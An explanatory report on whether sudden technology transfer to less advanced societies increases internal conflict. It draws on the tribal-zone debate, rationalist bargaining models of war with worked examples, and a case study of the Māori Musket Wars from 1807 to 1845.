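# Rapid technology transfer to a less advanced society and the risk of more internal conflict

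## What the claim says and how it can be tested

When a society suddenly acquires weapons, tools, crops or medicines that it did not develop, its own groups may fight each other more often, or kill more people when they do. The best-known case is the Musket Wars among the Māori of New Zealand in the early nineteenth century. In *The Violent Edge of Empire*, the anthropologists Ferguson and Whitehead cite their colleague David Turton on a smaller case in the Horn of Africa, between two groups that were already enemies. When one side obtained automatic weapons, wholesale slaughter replaced individual killings.

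### Terms

Technology transfer is the passing of a weapon, tool, crop, medicine or skill from a supplier that has it to a recipient society that did not develop it, by gift, sale, theft or imitation. "Less advanced" describes a society's technique, never its people. Farmers in the Americas first bred maize and manioc, and West Africans adopted both crops, so the Americas were the advanced side in that exchange. The same technique can also be more advanced in one place than in another. Early muskets usually had no decisive advantage over native weapons in range, accuracy or rate of fire, as Ferguson and Whitehead note, and in wet climates they often did not work at all.

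Internal conflict here means organised violence between groups within the recipient society, as opposed to conquest by the supplier. "Society" is used loosely, because in much of the historical record it refers to a region of independent villages or tribes that traded, intermarried and fought, with no government over them.

A transfer can affect the onset of fighting (whether it starts), its frequency (how often it occurs) or its lethality (how many die each time), and it can change one of these without changing the others. When the Iroquois of north-eastern North America first faced firearms in battle, they fought in lines. The French explorer Samuel de Champlain and his men opened fire, killed several and routed the rest, and from then on the Iroquois relied more on surprise attack. Guns would therefore appear to have made the region more peaceful if researchers counted pitched battles,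 but probably less peaceful if they counted raids.

### The argument in four premises

One can set the argument out as four premises, the last of them drawn from the rest:

1. The new means arrive faster than the society's rules for limiting violence can adapt.
2. They reach some groups before others, or they raise the population.
3. The groups have rivalries that no common authority can settle.
4. Therefore violence exceeds what would have occurred without the transfer.

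Speed matters because institutions that keep the peace take time to build. Ferguson and Whitehead observe that new group identities can form quickly at a violent frontier, while the associations that hold a larger society together, such as age-grades (groups of men initiated together by their elders), cannot form during an upheaval. They blame this on the general turmoil of European contact, of which imported goods were only one part. They link uneven access to conflict more directly, arguing that a side that gets effective firearms before its enemy runs much less risk in attacking, which encourages it to attack again.

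The idea that rivals without a common authority will tend to fight goes back to Thomas Hobbes in the seventeenth century. *War Before Civilization* (Keeley 1996) describes a modern school of anthropologists who hold that almost any dispute can lead to war if no powerful third party can adjudicate or suppress it. If they are right, societies without such a third party were already fighting often before any imported technology arrived. An imported weapon could then do little to make war more frequent, but it could make war much deadlier.

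The other premises make extra violence more likely but do not guarantee it, and how much more likely depends on the case. One group might gain so large a lead that its rivals submit without a fight, or a new crop might relieve the shortage that people were fighting about. The premises also do not apply to some recipients. Keeley describes the Polar Inuit of north-western Greenland, a band of some 200 people so isolated that they did not know anyone else existed until a European explorer reached them early in the nineteenth century. Their relations with Europeans, and with the other Inuit who came later, were always friendly. Keeley offers this as a counterexample to the theory that Western goods inevitably turn peaceful people violent. It is a valid counterexample to that theory but not to the four premises, because the Polar Inuit had no rivals.

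Several mechanisms could carry a society from the transfer to the violence:

- A power shift, meaning a change in the chance that each side would win if they fought, can give one side or both a reason to fight now.
- Where sellers of arms take captives or plunder as payment, buyers have to raid in order to arm themselves.
- Customary restraint, the rules, rituals and authorities by which a society limits fighting and makes peace, can give way when the means of violence pass to people whom those authorities do not control.
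- Population pressure, which is competition for land and other resources, grows when crops or medicines raise numbers faster than the means of support.
- A community can split into factions over how to deal with the supplier, with some leaders urging attack and others conciliation.

### Conquest and disease

Two other claims about contact between unequal societies are easy to confuse with this one, partly because they describe much larger disasters. One is that suppliers conquer recipients. Ferguson and Whitehead sort the wars around an expanding state into wars of resistance against the state, "ethnic soldiering", in which indigenous people fight under the control or influence of the state's agents, and internecine war, in which indigenous people fight one another for their own interests. This report counts internecine war as internal conflict, but not wars of resistance. Ethnic soldiering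 is harder to classify, because the supplier pays for the war and often picks the enemy, but native allies also used European backing to pursue grievances they already had. Ferguson and Whitehead admit that many wars fit more than one category, so any count of "internal" wars at a colonial frontier involves judgement.

The other claim is that contact kills through disease. In those parts of the Americas and the Pacific where people had no resistance to Old World infections, disease certainly killed more people than bullets did. A collapse in population after contact is therefore poor evidence of internal war. But disease did not always come with the goods. The population of North Africa grew under Roman rule, and in the highlands of New Guinea, modern medicine limited the damage and the population rose substantially after contact. Cases like these help show what weapons and tools do without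 an epidemic. Where goods and disease arrived together, their effects are hard to separate because an epidemic can itself cause fighting. The Iroquois, for example, went to war for captives, including adult men, whom they adopted to replace their dead.

### Problems of evidence

Whether violence "exceeds what would have occurred without the transfer" cannot be observed directly, because there is no otherwise identical society that did not receive guns. Comparing the same society before and after the transfer seldom isolates the effect of the guns, because other conditions usually change too. Hall (1993), reviewing *War in the Tribal Zone*, the book that opens with Ferguson and Whitehead's chapter, summarises an example from Papua New Guinea. After independence, the state's power to police the hinterland declined, young men increasingly acquired guns by trade or by making them, and fighting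 between groups returned. In about 1991 the state regained control. The guns may have caused the fighting, or weaker policing may have caused both the fighting and the demand for guns.

A better test is to compare neighbouring groups that acquired the same technology, such as guns, at different dates, and to check whether violence rose in each group when the technology arrived. A weakness of this test is that chance rarely decided which groups got guns first. Some were near a trading post, and others wanted guns for a war they were already planning.

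The recorded cases are also a biased sample, because a transfer that sets off a war is more likely to be written about than one that people absorb quietly. Ferguson and Whitehead concede that this applies to their own book, which set out to study war. They write that if it had covered the frontier as a whole, intense militarisation would have appeared at one end of a range, with peaceful contact at the other. In a note, they also cite a case that counts against the theory. Scholars had long thought that the Western Woods Cree of Canada expanded westward by force once they acquired guns, but Smith concluded in 1987 that they had not. It seems historians had found a war of expansion because they expected guns to produce one. Selection also affects the wider debate over prehistoric violence. *The prehistory of violence and war* traces much of the disagreement there to different sampling and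 sourcing techniques, especially the difference between researchers who choose their own cases and those who sample systematically.

Differing definitions add to the confusion. Keeley complains that ethnographers tend to call killings feud or murder when a band has only a handful of adult men. The Kung San of the Kalahari had a reputation for being peaceful, though their homicide rate between 1920 and 1955 was four times that of the United States. *The controversial origins of war and peace* (Glowacki 2024) avoids the problem by defining war as coalitionary killing between groups, regardless of the weapons used or the number of victims. Under a stricter definition, a shipment of rifles could cause a "feud" to be reclassified as a "war" when only the number of dead had changed.

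Testing the claim also requires a written record of how a people fought before the transfer, but the writers usually arrived with the goods or after them. Steel cutting tools are by one estimate three to nine times as efficient as stone, and people wanted them enough to trade them along native routes far beyond any European settlement. Steel had typically replaced stone before a trained observer arrived. Informants also had reasons to shape what they told Europeans about their wars, since the account might influence where a trader went next.

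### The tribal-zone argument

Ferguson and Whitehead built a theory around this gap in the records. In *War in the Tribal Zone* (1992), they used "tribal zone" to mean an area continuously affected by a nearby state but not administered by it. Goods, germs, animals and refugees move through it well before soldiers and missionaries arrive. In their view, the result is often militarisation. Armed collective violence increases, and its conduct, purposes and technology adapt rapidly to the threats that state expansion creates. On this account, what ethnographers described as ancient tribal custom was in many cases a recent response to contact. Ferguson had argued that Western contact was the most general cause of known warfare in Amazonia, a claim that covers only warfare for which there is evidence. The Yanomami of Venezuela and Brazil are the most contested case, and Ferguson was still responding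 to the ethnographer Napoleon Chagnon about them in *History, explanation, and war among the Yanomami* (2015).

The most persuasive support comes from evidence that does not depend on observers. The archaeologist George MacDonald excavated forts on the Pacific Northwest coast of North America. Ferguson and Whitehead read them as evidence that militarism intensified along inland trade routes as European items came in from the east, 75 years or more before Europeans made direct contact on that coast. If the dating is right, preparations for war increased after the imported goods arrived but before the Europeans did. The range of the book's cases also lends the claim some support. Hall was struck that the pattern held for ancient Rome and Sri Lanka as well as for seventeenth-century Africa and modern New Guinea, though the editors had looked for wars at frontiers and could be expected to find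 them.

In the main reply, Keeley accepted that contact changed native warfare but disputed how fast, how much and from what starting point. He thought observation could not refute the tribal zone idea, because any group that an ethnographer reaches will have had an epidemic, some trade goods or at least the disturbance of a visitor. He compared it to his father's joke that the flesh of a watermelon is white until someone breaks the skin, when it instantly turns red. He also asked why European goods should be special. He argued that if new weapons, desirable trade items, migrations and epidemics cause war now, they should also have caused it before there were states, because all of them existed then.

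Keeley's first evidence came from surveys. In a sample of fifty societies, only five had fought rarely or never, and earlier wars had driven four of those five into isolated refuges. Of 157 Native groups in western North America, seven apparently took no part in warfare or raiding. These figures support his case less strongly than he wanted, since they largely rest on the ethnographic reports that Ferguson and Whitehead distrust. Cultural Survival's *Tribal Warfare and "Ethnic" Conflict* also accepts that well over 90 percent of known peoples have made war, but adds that "archaeology tells a different story".

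Some of the archaeology does support Keeley, though. At several enclosures that early farmers in Britain built from about 4000 BC, excavators found thousands of flint arrowheads concentrated along the palisades and at the gates, and some of the sites burned down at about the time of the attacks. Troynovant's review of *War Before Civilization* quotes another of his examples, the walled pueblo at Sand Canyon in Colorado. Attackers burned almost all of it in the late thirteenth century, before any European goods had reached the area, and left bodies on the floors. Such finds establish that people fought destructive wars before contact, but they cannot show how often. Glowacki, reviewing the dispute nearly three decades later, concludes that small-scale war and cooperation between groups are both older than farming and settled life.

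This damages the idea, which Keeley attributed to his opponents, that contact spoiled a peaceful world. Hall had already pointed out that the book claims contact increased violence, not that contact created it. If prehistoric peoples did pass weapons and trade goods to each other, as Keeley supposed, the tribal-zone theory reduces by his own account to the claim that contact "merely brought some new weapons to fight with and new items to fight over". That smaller claim is the one that matters for the study of technology transfer, and the two sides disagree about it less than their tone suggests.

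The claim remains unproven as a claim about technology. Contact brought guns and steel together with epidemics, displaced neighbours, slave buyers and foreign armies seeking allies, and the tribal-zone cases mostly show their combined effect. Ferguson and Whitehead themselves warn against assuming that any particular contact-related cause was at work in a given war. Isolating the effect of a weapon or crop requires cases where the date of its arrival is known, some groups had it before others, and the fighting before and after that date was recorded.

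## Why a sudden change in relative power can lead to war

If two groups fight over land, both suffer losses, whoever wins. They would do better to avoid those losses by agreeing beforehand on a division that reflects each side's chance of winning. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) treats why groups fight anyway as the central puzzle about war. In its example, two people divide $100. They can fight for the whole sum at a cost of $20 each, with an even chance of winning, so fighting is worth $30 on average to each of them (half of $100, less $20). Any split that gives both more than $30 is better than war. The same reasoning holds when one side is stronger, except that the stronger side gets more.

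Better weapons therefore do not explain a war by themselves. A group with muskets can demand a larger share, and its neighbour, knowing the odds, ought to concede it. The lack of a common authority does not explain a war either. Fearon accepts that without a government nothing stops groups from using force, but he asks why they would choose something so destructive. He finds two main ways for a bargain to fail. The sides may disagree about who would win and have reasons to hide what they know, or they may face a commitment problem, in which both would prefer a deal but one side cannot credibly promise to keep to it after growing stronger. A sudden transfer of weapons can create a commitment problem even when everyone understands the situation perfectly.

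### A worked example

Suppose groups A and B dispute land that yields 100 in each of two seasons. A war costs each side 15 and gives the winner all the remaining yield. A has already bought guns and would win a war this season with probability 0.8. B will have guns by next season, when A's chance will drop to 0.5.

If A attacks now, it can expect 0.8 × 200 − 15 = 145, and B can expect 0.2 × 200 − 15 = 25. These add up to 170, which is 30 less than the land yields, so both would prefer many divisions to war, such as 160 for A and 40 for B.

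A cannot collect 160 at once, because the most B can give up this season is the whole yield of 100. Next season A could expect only 0.5 × 100 − 15 = 35 from fighting, so if B is then making the offers, it will offer only 35. Waiting is therefore worth at most 135 to A, 10 less than attacking, so A attacks.

B would gladly promise the missing 10, since giving A 45 next season would still leave B with 55, much more than the 25 it can expect from war. But once B has guns, it has no reason to give more than 35, and A knows this. B could make up the difference if it had something else to hand over now, such as livestock worth more than 10. It could also limit its own purchase of guns. Fearon points out that a rising side can have good reason to give away some of its new strength, since this may prevent an attack.

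The table shows how the result changes with A's chances of winning, if B makes the offers next season.

| A's chance now | A's chance next season | Value to A of attacking now | Most A can get by waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 145 | 135 | A attacks |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 145 | 155 | A deal exists |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 145 | 165 | A deal exists |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 85 | 135 | A deal exists |

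In the third row A keeps its lead for good, and B can prevent war by giving A 80 this season and 65 the next, though this is unfair to B. In the last row both groups get guns at once, and an even split gives each 100, more than the 85 it would get from fighting. A attacks only in the first row, where it has a large lead that is about to end. On this reasoning, the Māori leader Hongi Hika's advantage in muskets was dangerous partly because his rivals could buy muskets too. Fearon stresses that the declining side fights to avoid the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it does not fear a future attack.

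Neighbours are likely to plan more than two seasons ahead, and when more seasons are at stake, a smaller shift in power can lead to war. If the land yields 100 in each of four seasons, a fall in A's chance of winning from 0.8 to 0.7 is enough to make A attack (305 from fighting against 295 from waiting), because the one season's yield that B can hand over is a smaller part of the total. A group without guns can also have reason to attack before its rival's first shipment lands. If three seasons are at stake and the group's chance of winning is about to fall from 0.5 to 0.2, it can expect 135 from attacking at once but at most 125 from waiting. *Will Competition Over Advanced AI Lead to War* applies the same commitment problem to a state close to building superintelligent AI.

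### How large and how fast the shift must be

The first row of the table depends on B making the offers next season. If A made them instead, it could claim everything above the 35 that B could get by fighting. Waiting would then be worth up to 165 to A, and there would be no need for war. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a stricter condition that does not depend on who makes the offers. Bargaining is certain to fail if

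(what the rising side could get by fighting next period) − (what it could get by fighting now) > bargaining surplus,

where the surplus is what there is to divide, less what the two sides could get by fighting now. In the example the surplus is 200 − 170 = 30. B could get 25 by fighting now and 35 by fighting next season, an increase of only 10. A's chance next season would have to fall below 0.3 for the increase to exceed 30. If it falls to somewhere between 0.3 and 0.6, war depends on who has the upper hand in the bargaining. Below 0.3, no credible offer can prevent it.

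Powell also considers a dispute that continues indefinitely between patient opponents. If war destroys a fraction *d* of what is at stake, the sides will fight when the shift in the chance of winning exceeds *d*/(1 − *d*). This threshold is about 11 percentage points if war destroys a tenth of the value and about 33 if it destroys a quarter. A shipment of guns that causes a war between groups whose wars do little damage could therefore leave the peace intact between groups whose wars are far more destructive.

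Powell's condition depends on how much power shifts per period. A change of 30 points spread over ten seasons need not cause a war even if the same change in one season would, because the declining side can concede a little each time. Kim and Morrow argue that when people anticipate a shift, the declining side grants the rising side's demands as the rising side grows stronger, so grievances never accumulate. This is the best reason to expect sudden transfers to be more dangerous than gradual ones.

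Powell finds the same problem where the disputed object is itself a source of strength. In 1939, Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. According to Fearon, the Finns refused largely because they expected Stalin to use the islands to press for more. A harbour where foreign ships sell guns could create the same problem in a local dispute, because whoever gets it gains a lasting advantage and it is hard to hand over gradually.

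He also describes how war can start because staying armed costs too much. Suppose that A and B are evenly matched but must each spend 20 per season on guns and powder to deter the other. Two seasons of peace with an even split leave each with 100 − 40 = 60. A war this season, after which neither needs to arm again, is worth 85 − 20 = 65 to each. Both would be better off if they disarmed together, but neither can trust the other to do it. This motive doesn't depend on a shift in power, so giving both sides guns at the same time would not remove it. The price of imported powder could matter as much as who gets it first.

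### Mistakes, fear and cheaper fighting

A transfer can also cause a war because people misjudge their own strength. If both players in the $100 example are sure of winning, each values war at $80, and no split can satisfy both. New weapons make this mistake more likely. Fearon notes that analysts on opposing sides can reach different conclusions about what a technology will do in battle, although he does not count this as a fully rational explanation. A side with a more accurate estimate may also be unable to correct the other. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. The Japanese could not have corrected the Russians without revealing how they planned to win, and the Russians would have had little reason to believe them.

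A demonstration of the new weapon might prevent a war of this kind, but it would not help A and B, who already agree on every number. A war's length is another way to tell the two apart. Powell, citing Fearon's later work, argues that opponents usually know each other's strength and resolve after a few years of fighting, so misjudgement cannot easily explain a long war. Of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years.

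Fear can produce conflict even between groups that only want to keep what they have. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, defined the security dilemma as the problem that many of the ways a state tries to make itself safer make others less safe. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but that navy inevitably threatened any country with a coast or colonies. Jervis thought that fear of being exploited drove the dilemma most strongly, and that small states would feel this fear more than large ones because they are easier to destroy. A village that one night attack could wipe out is even more vulnerable, so it has more reason to worry when its neighbour buys guns for protection.

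The severity of the dilemma depends partly on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether it is easier to attack or to defend. Where defence is easier, a group can wait to see what its neighbour does. Technology can shift the balance either way. Guns, for example, can help a group defend a palisade or ambush its enemies.

Fearon objects that fear does not by itself explain why the two sides cannot strike a bargain. But he does find one case in which no bargain is stable, which is when striking first greatly improves the odds of winning. Suppose that A and B are evenly matched, but whichever attacks by surprise wins with probability 0.7. A surprise attack is then worth 0.7 × 200 − 15 = 125 to each side. The land yields only 200, so no division can give both sides 125, and one of them will always prefer to attack. In this example, the same is true whenever the attacker's chance of winning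 is above 0.575. Fearon doubts that this alone has caused many wars, because even in July 1914 the European powers had already lived at peace for years with the same weapons. That reason for doubt is much weaker when the weapons have only just arrived.

Firearms can also reduce the losses attackers expect from fighting, by lowering their risk as Ferguson and Whitehead described. On Fearon's account, this narrows the range of acceptable bargains but does not create a commitment problem, so the better-armed side should collect more tribute rather than fight more wars. Smaller losses do make a power shift more dangerous. If war took 5 from each side instead of 15, the surplus from avoiding it would shrink from 30 to 10, and bargaining would fail, whoever made the offers, once A's chance of winning next season fell below 0.5 instead of below 0.3.

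### Where the example may not fit

In real groups, leaders' interests differ from those of their followers. In another of Powell's models, a faction in power takes its country to war because victory would help it stay in power. Suppose that A's leader keeps 80 percent of the group's income while in office and 20 percent after losing it. The leader has a 0.5 chance of keeping office in peacetime and a 0.9 chance after a victory. War now is worth about 103 to the leader, even after personally paying its whole cost of 15. A peace deal would have to bring A about 207 to match that, but the land yields only 200, so the leader prefers war even if the balance of power between A and B never changes. Weak leaders are also a problem, because a chief who cannot restrain young men with new guns cannot promise peace on their behalf.

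Some people also fight for revenge or prestige. Fearon's puzzle does not arise if a group enjoys fighting for its own sake. In the example, if A valued revenge at more than 30, no division of the land would satisfy both sides, even with a stable balance of power. If A would accept a payment in place of revenge, the two sides could include that payment in their bargain. If it would not, guns may make an old feud deadlier without giving anyone a new reason to fight.

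Alliances can reduce or enlarge the shift. If B borrows enough guns from an ally this season to cut A's chance of winning from 0.8 to 0.6, attacking is worth only 105 to A, while waiting is still worth up to 135. But if B's ally will not be ready until next season, A has even more reason to attack now.

The assumption that the winner keeps everything matters for small-scale war because a raid that kills a few people leaves the rival free to buy guns next season. To secure its advantage, A has to destroy the other group, drive it off the land or keep it from trading. The commitment problem therefore explains wars of expulsion better than it explains ordinary raiding, which groups may carry on for other reasons.

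The example also assumes that B's guns will arrive whatever anyone does. *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War* considers a side that chooses whether to arm. If its rival can see the choice, peace always prevails, because the threat of attack deters the side from arming. If the side can arm unnoticed, the rival may attack on suspicion, even when the side is not arming. Secret purchases would then be more dangerous than open ones. Deterrence fails when a trader or foreign government delivers guns that the recipient did not choose to buy, because the recipient cannot prevent the shift by holding back.

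### Whether power shifts predict wars

*Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) reports the closest test of the worked example, a laboratory experiment in which players bargained in two stages. Between the stages, the rising player's chance of winning a fight increased. The rising player made the offers, and the declining player chose whether to accept or fight. Smaller shifts led to fewer preventive wars, which a side starts now to avoid bargaining from a weaker position later. This supports the reasoning about how people respond to a shift, but players in a laboratory do not risk being killed if they fight.

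Historical tests are harder because the theory depends on how powerful leaders expect their rivals to become, and records usually show only how powerful those rivals were. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015) therefore estimates future power with a statistical model. In pairs of states, the more one state's chance of winning a war was expected to rise, the more likely the other was to start a war against it. *Preventive War and Sovereign Debt* (2022) adds the theoretical result that less likely but more extreme shifts in power are the most dangerous. If this applies to arms transfers, a small chance that a rival will obtain a decisive weapon could be more dangerous than the near certainty that it will obtain a modest one. The paper's historical evidence, from pairs of major powers between 1816 and 1992, is for a different result, which concerns the interest rate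 on government debt.

Estimates of how many wars fit this pattern vary widely. *Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* puts the share at 29 percent of 79 major interstate wars, but this includes pre-emptive wars, in which one side attacks to gain the advantage of striking first. The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. Levy, in *Preventive War*, could think of no case in which the preventive motive was enough by itself to cause war. Fearon's reading of 1914 lies between these views. Fear of Russia's growing military power made German leaders more willing to risk war, but they also seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

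A power shift is therefore better understood as a risk factor for war than as a complete cause. The statistical evidence comes from states, whose armies and alliances left records, and it may not apply to villages or tribes. For these groups, the most useful evidence is the timing of attacks. If the commitment problem was causing attacks, they should cluster in the period when one group had the new weapon and its rivals were about to get it, then become less frequent once everyone had it. If they remained just as common, something other than the temporary lead was sustaining them.

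## Muskets among the Māori, 1807–1845

New Zealand offers a partial test of that timing. Perhaps 100,000 Māori lived there in the early nineteenth century, in independent tribes that had fought one another long before Europeans came. One tribe acquired large numbers of muskets several years before most of the others.

### Earlier warfare and the first muskets

Before they had muskets, Māori men fought hand to hand with weapons of wood and stone, in the months when they weren't needed to tend crops. NZHistory, a New Zealand history website, describes these wars as often ritualised, with relatively few deaths, though the losers sometimes had to move to poorer land. An offence called for *utu*, the restoring of balance, which could mean a negotiated peace or revenge. Success in war raised a group's *mana*, or standing.

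The first muskets that Europeans sold to Māori were few and bad. In 1807 or 1808, about 500 warriors of Ngāpuhi, the tribe around the Bay of Islands in the far north, took a handful of them south to attack Ngāti Whātua and Te Roroa. According to RNZ's broadcast history *The Musket Wars*, the defenders struck first, while Ngāpuhi were eating at Moremonui. The Ngāti Whātua leader Murupaenga ordered his men to drop to the ground when the muskets fired, and they reached Ngāpuhi before anyone could reload. A Te Roroa chief who was related to Ngāpuhi by marriage eventually stopped the killing. Two of Hongi Hika's brothers were killed, and Hongi survived by hiding in a swamp.

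A few guns had therefore made no difference, or had even hurt the side that relied on them. Hongi, who took over as war leader, concluded from this and later campaigns that muskets would work if he had enough. Custom also obliged him to avenge the defeat.

### Hongi Hika's campaigns

Hongi needed ships to visit him so that he could buy guns. He went to Sydney in 1814 and encouraged the Church Missionary Society to set up a mission under his protection. *Hongi Hika* (Ballara, 1990) explains that the missionaries angered him by refusing to trade in muskets, but that he kept protecting them because the bay's reputation for safety attracted captains who would. The bay became the most popular New Zealand port for European vessels, which gave Ngāpuhi a near monopoly of the firearms trade, according to *Firearms on the fringe of empire* (Hepburn-Roper, 2022). Observers on a British naval ship estimated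 that the tribe had about 500 muskets in 1820.

The large raids began before Hongi's best-known purchase of muskets. In 1818 his expedition destroyed some 50 villages down the east coast and brought back about 2,000 captives. In 1820 he travelled to England, where he helped a Cambridge professor compile a Māori dictionary and met George IV. NZHistory's *Hongi Hika* records that on the way home, in 1821, he traded most of the presents he had received for 300 muskets in Sydney. He kept a suit of armour, which soon saved his life.

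Hongi's neighbours in the Bay of Islands were the first to react. They bought muskets to defend themselves against his kin group, and then joined it in attacking tribes to the south that had few guns or none. Combined northern forces defeated Ngāti Pāoa and Ngāti Maru in 1821, the Waikato tribes in 1822 and Te Arawa in 1823. The attackers hauled canoes overland for twelve days to reach Te Arawa on their island in Lake Rotorua.

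The defeat of Waikato at Mātakitaki shows how hard it is to separate the effect of musket fire from the panic it caused. About 3,000 Ngāpuhi faced some 5,000 people sheltering in three *pā*, or forts. The Waikato leader Te Wherowhero first killed about a hundred men in one Ngāpuhi camp and captured some of their guns. Ngāpuhi then opened fire from across the river. People who had never heard such a noise tried to escape, a bridge over a deep ditch collapsed under their weight, and many were crushed to death. RNZ puts the Waikato dead at up to 1,500, but nobody knows how many of them were shot. Ballara thought that panic contributed much to the northern victories, because the guns were often faulty and people who had only heard of them lived in great fear. If so, the northerners would have lost part of their advantage as soon as their opponents became familiar with muskets, even if those opponents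 had none of their own.

Custom still limited how Māori used the guns. In 1819 northern and southern Ngāpuhi had access to muskets but fought a battle with traditional weapons, because they were close kin and wanted to avoid heavy losses. Ngāpuhi did not show the same restraint toward more distant enemies. In 1825 Hongi finally beat Ngāti Whātua in a major battle that killed one of his sons. A musket ball passed through Hongi's chest in 1827, and he died of the wound the following year.

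### How Māori paid for muskets

In 1820, one musket cost 200 baskets of potatoes or up to 15 pigs, according to Keane's *Musket wars* in Te Ara, New Zealand's online encyclopedia. Traders also took timber. The Dictionary of NZ Biography's *Te Hinaki* describes a Ngāti Pāoa chief who delivered 50 spars, the poles that carry a ship's sails, for a single gun. Most of the guns were cheap models made for export. *Tribal Guns, Tribal Gunners* (Bentley, 1997) argues that traders rarely supplied anything better before the 1830s because a poor musket guaranteed that the buyer would return for another.

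These prices changed who did the farming. Ritual rules required men to grow the *kūmara*, or sweet potato, and the same men were the warriors. The potato, which Europeans had introduced, was not subject to these rules, so women and captives could grow it to trade for guns while the men were away fighting. It also yielded more food per hectare and kept well, so it fed the warriors on the march.

Captives supplied much of the labour. Hongi put his captives to work on potatoes and flax, using iron tools bought from the missionaries. He took another 2,000 people in 1821. More captives meant more produce to sell, which meant more muskets and further raids. Some of his own people starved while others were selling pork and potatoes to the ships. Collectors in Europe also wanted preserved tattooed heads, and RNZ reports that traders would give one musket for two heads. Some captors had captives tattooed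 and killed to meet the demand.

From around 1830, Māori paid for muskets mainly in flax, which sailing ships needed for rope. Pole's *Flax/Harakeke*, which takes several figures from Dorothy Urlich's 1970 study of the trade, reports that tiny Kāpiti Island exported 102 tons to Sydney in 1830, worth about 255 muskets. This was roughly an eighth of New Zealand's flax exports that year, so at the same rate the whole export would have bought about 2,000 muskets.

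Keane points out that a tribe had to keep up this effort only until it had enough guns, after which its production could return to normal. Until then, the effort gave people a reason to raid that had little to do with who was stronger.

### How the other tribes caught up

By 1826 a missionary was reporting "many thousand" guns, both in the Bay of Islands and at the River Thames, where Ngāti Maru had lost to Hongi five years earlier. NZHistory's *The Musket Wars* dates the end of Ngāpuhi dominance to 1825. The first tribes to suffer then began to attack. Te Wherowhero, who had escaped from Mātakitaki, took Waikato forces into Ngāpuhi's region in 1828 and 1832, and invaded Taranaki, on the west coast, several times.

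People displaced by these wars spread the fighting further. In 1821 Waikato drove Te Rauparaha and his tribe, Ngāti Toa, from Kāwhia Harbour. They migrated south, seized Kāpiti Island and the land around it, where European ships came to trade, and from about 1827 attacked the tribes of the South Island. Their conquests slowed after Ngāi Tahu, the main tribe there, obtained muskets. In 1833 and 1834 Ngāi Tahu sent two expeditions the length of the island to take revenge. The threat from Ngāti Toa had also ended an internal war, the bitter feud of 1826–27 among Ngāi Tahu kin on Banks Peninsula.

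Māori meanwhile rebuilt their forts. Keane describes the new "gunfighter" *pā* as having a light outer stockade that delayed a charge at close range and a stronger inner one that defenders fired through from a trench behind it. Later builders angled the walls so that defenders could shoot along them at anyone who reached the main stockade, and hung bundles of green flax to deaden incoming shot. The advantage was shifting unevenly from attackers to defenders. In 1831–32 Waikato captured one large Taranaki fort, Pukerangiora, but failed to take another at Ngāmotu, and Taranaki forces beat them back at Te Namu.

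Tribes that acquired muskets late could suffer lasting losses of land. The colonial Native Land Court later fixed tribal boundaries as they had stood in 1840, so a tribe could keep land it had taken from neighbours who lacked guns, even after those neighbours had caught up.

### The attack on the Moriori

In 1835 two Taranaki tribes from Te Rauparaha's alliance, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, invaded the Chatham Islands, far to the east of New Zealand. The Moriori who lived there were pacifists and had been isolated from the mainland for centuries. The invaders killed about 300 of them and enslaved most of the rest, then fought each other.

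RNZ traces the invasion to disputes within the alliance over rights to resources, as migrants crowded into the same territory. The Moriori had given no cause for revenge and had no part in the mainland tribes' rivalries. They were not arming either, so the invaders had no reason to fear losing their advantage. By 1835 the even spread of guns among the mainland tribes had made easy victories hard to find there, but it did not protect outsiders like the Moriori, whom two hard-pressed tribes easily defeated.

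### The death toll

Keane thinks about 20,000 people died from direct and indirect causes, but stresses that nobody knows the actual number. Bentley and RNZ give the same figure, and some accounts go as high as 40,000. Even the lower estimate is about a fifth of a population of perhaps 100,000. It averages around 500 deaths a year over the 38 years from 1807 to 1845, or about half a percent of the population annually, though the deaths were not spread evenly.

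No reliable estimate separates people killed in the fighting from those who died of hunger, exposure or disease as a result of it. RNZ includes deaths from disease in its total and says they are probably the main reason it is so high. New infections were arriving from Europe at the same time. War parties and refugees probably helped to spread them, but someone who caught influenza on a forced migration might also have caught it at home.

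Estimates of the number killed in individual battles have tended to fall when historians have examined those battles. Rawiri Taonui reports two examples from Ballara's later book *Taua* (2003) in a review for New Zealand Books. A third comes from Ballara's biography of Hongi, who gave his own count of the enemy dead.

| Battle | Inflated or disputed count | Lower count |
|---|---|---|
| Te Tōtara, 1821 | 1,000 | 60 |
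| Te Ika-a-Ranganui, 1825 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Kaiapoi, 1831 | more than 1,400 | 300 to 500 |

The three battles suggest that deaths in combat could have been well below 20,000, though they are too few to correct the national total, and Hongi's count may be wrong. Ballara also rejects early claims of 60,000 to 80,000 deaths. She argues that missionaries exaggerated the destruction, partly to win support for their work, and that visitors who saw empty districts did not realise that people commonly left in times of danger and returned later.

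### What caused the wars

*The Musket Wars* (Crosby, 1999) emphasises the musket. In Crosby's account, tribes with muskets took terrible revenge on their enemies, and potatoes enabled them to reach distant ones. The historian James Belich gave the potato more weight. He wrote that the wars began "when and because some Māori had muskets and potatoes" and stopped once everyone had them (quoted by RNZ).

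Ballara's *Taua* argues that most of these wars grew out of existing tensions and would have happened without muskets. In her account, war was already the final sanction in Māori politics when peacemaking failed. She accepts that muskets increased the number of people killed and enslaved, though by less than historians had assumed. She also disputes other writers' view that long-distance expeditions were a sign of a new kind of war. Several tribes traced their origins to such expeditions in earlier times, and at least two tribes set out on them in this period with relatively few muskets.

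Taonui rates her research far above Crosby's, which he thinks relied uncritically on early European writers. But he suspects that she underrates the musket's effect when only one side had it, since Māori would hardly have paid such prices for a weapon that gave no significant advantage. The size of the armies is also uncertain. Bentley writes of forces "of unprecedented size", while Pond, in *Martial arts*, a review of Crosby's book, warns against assuming that muskets made war parties larger.

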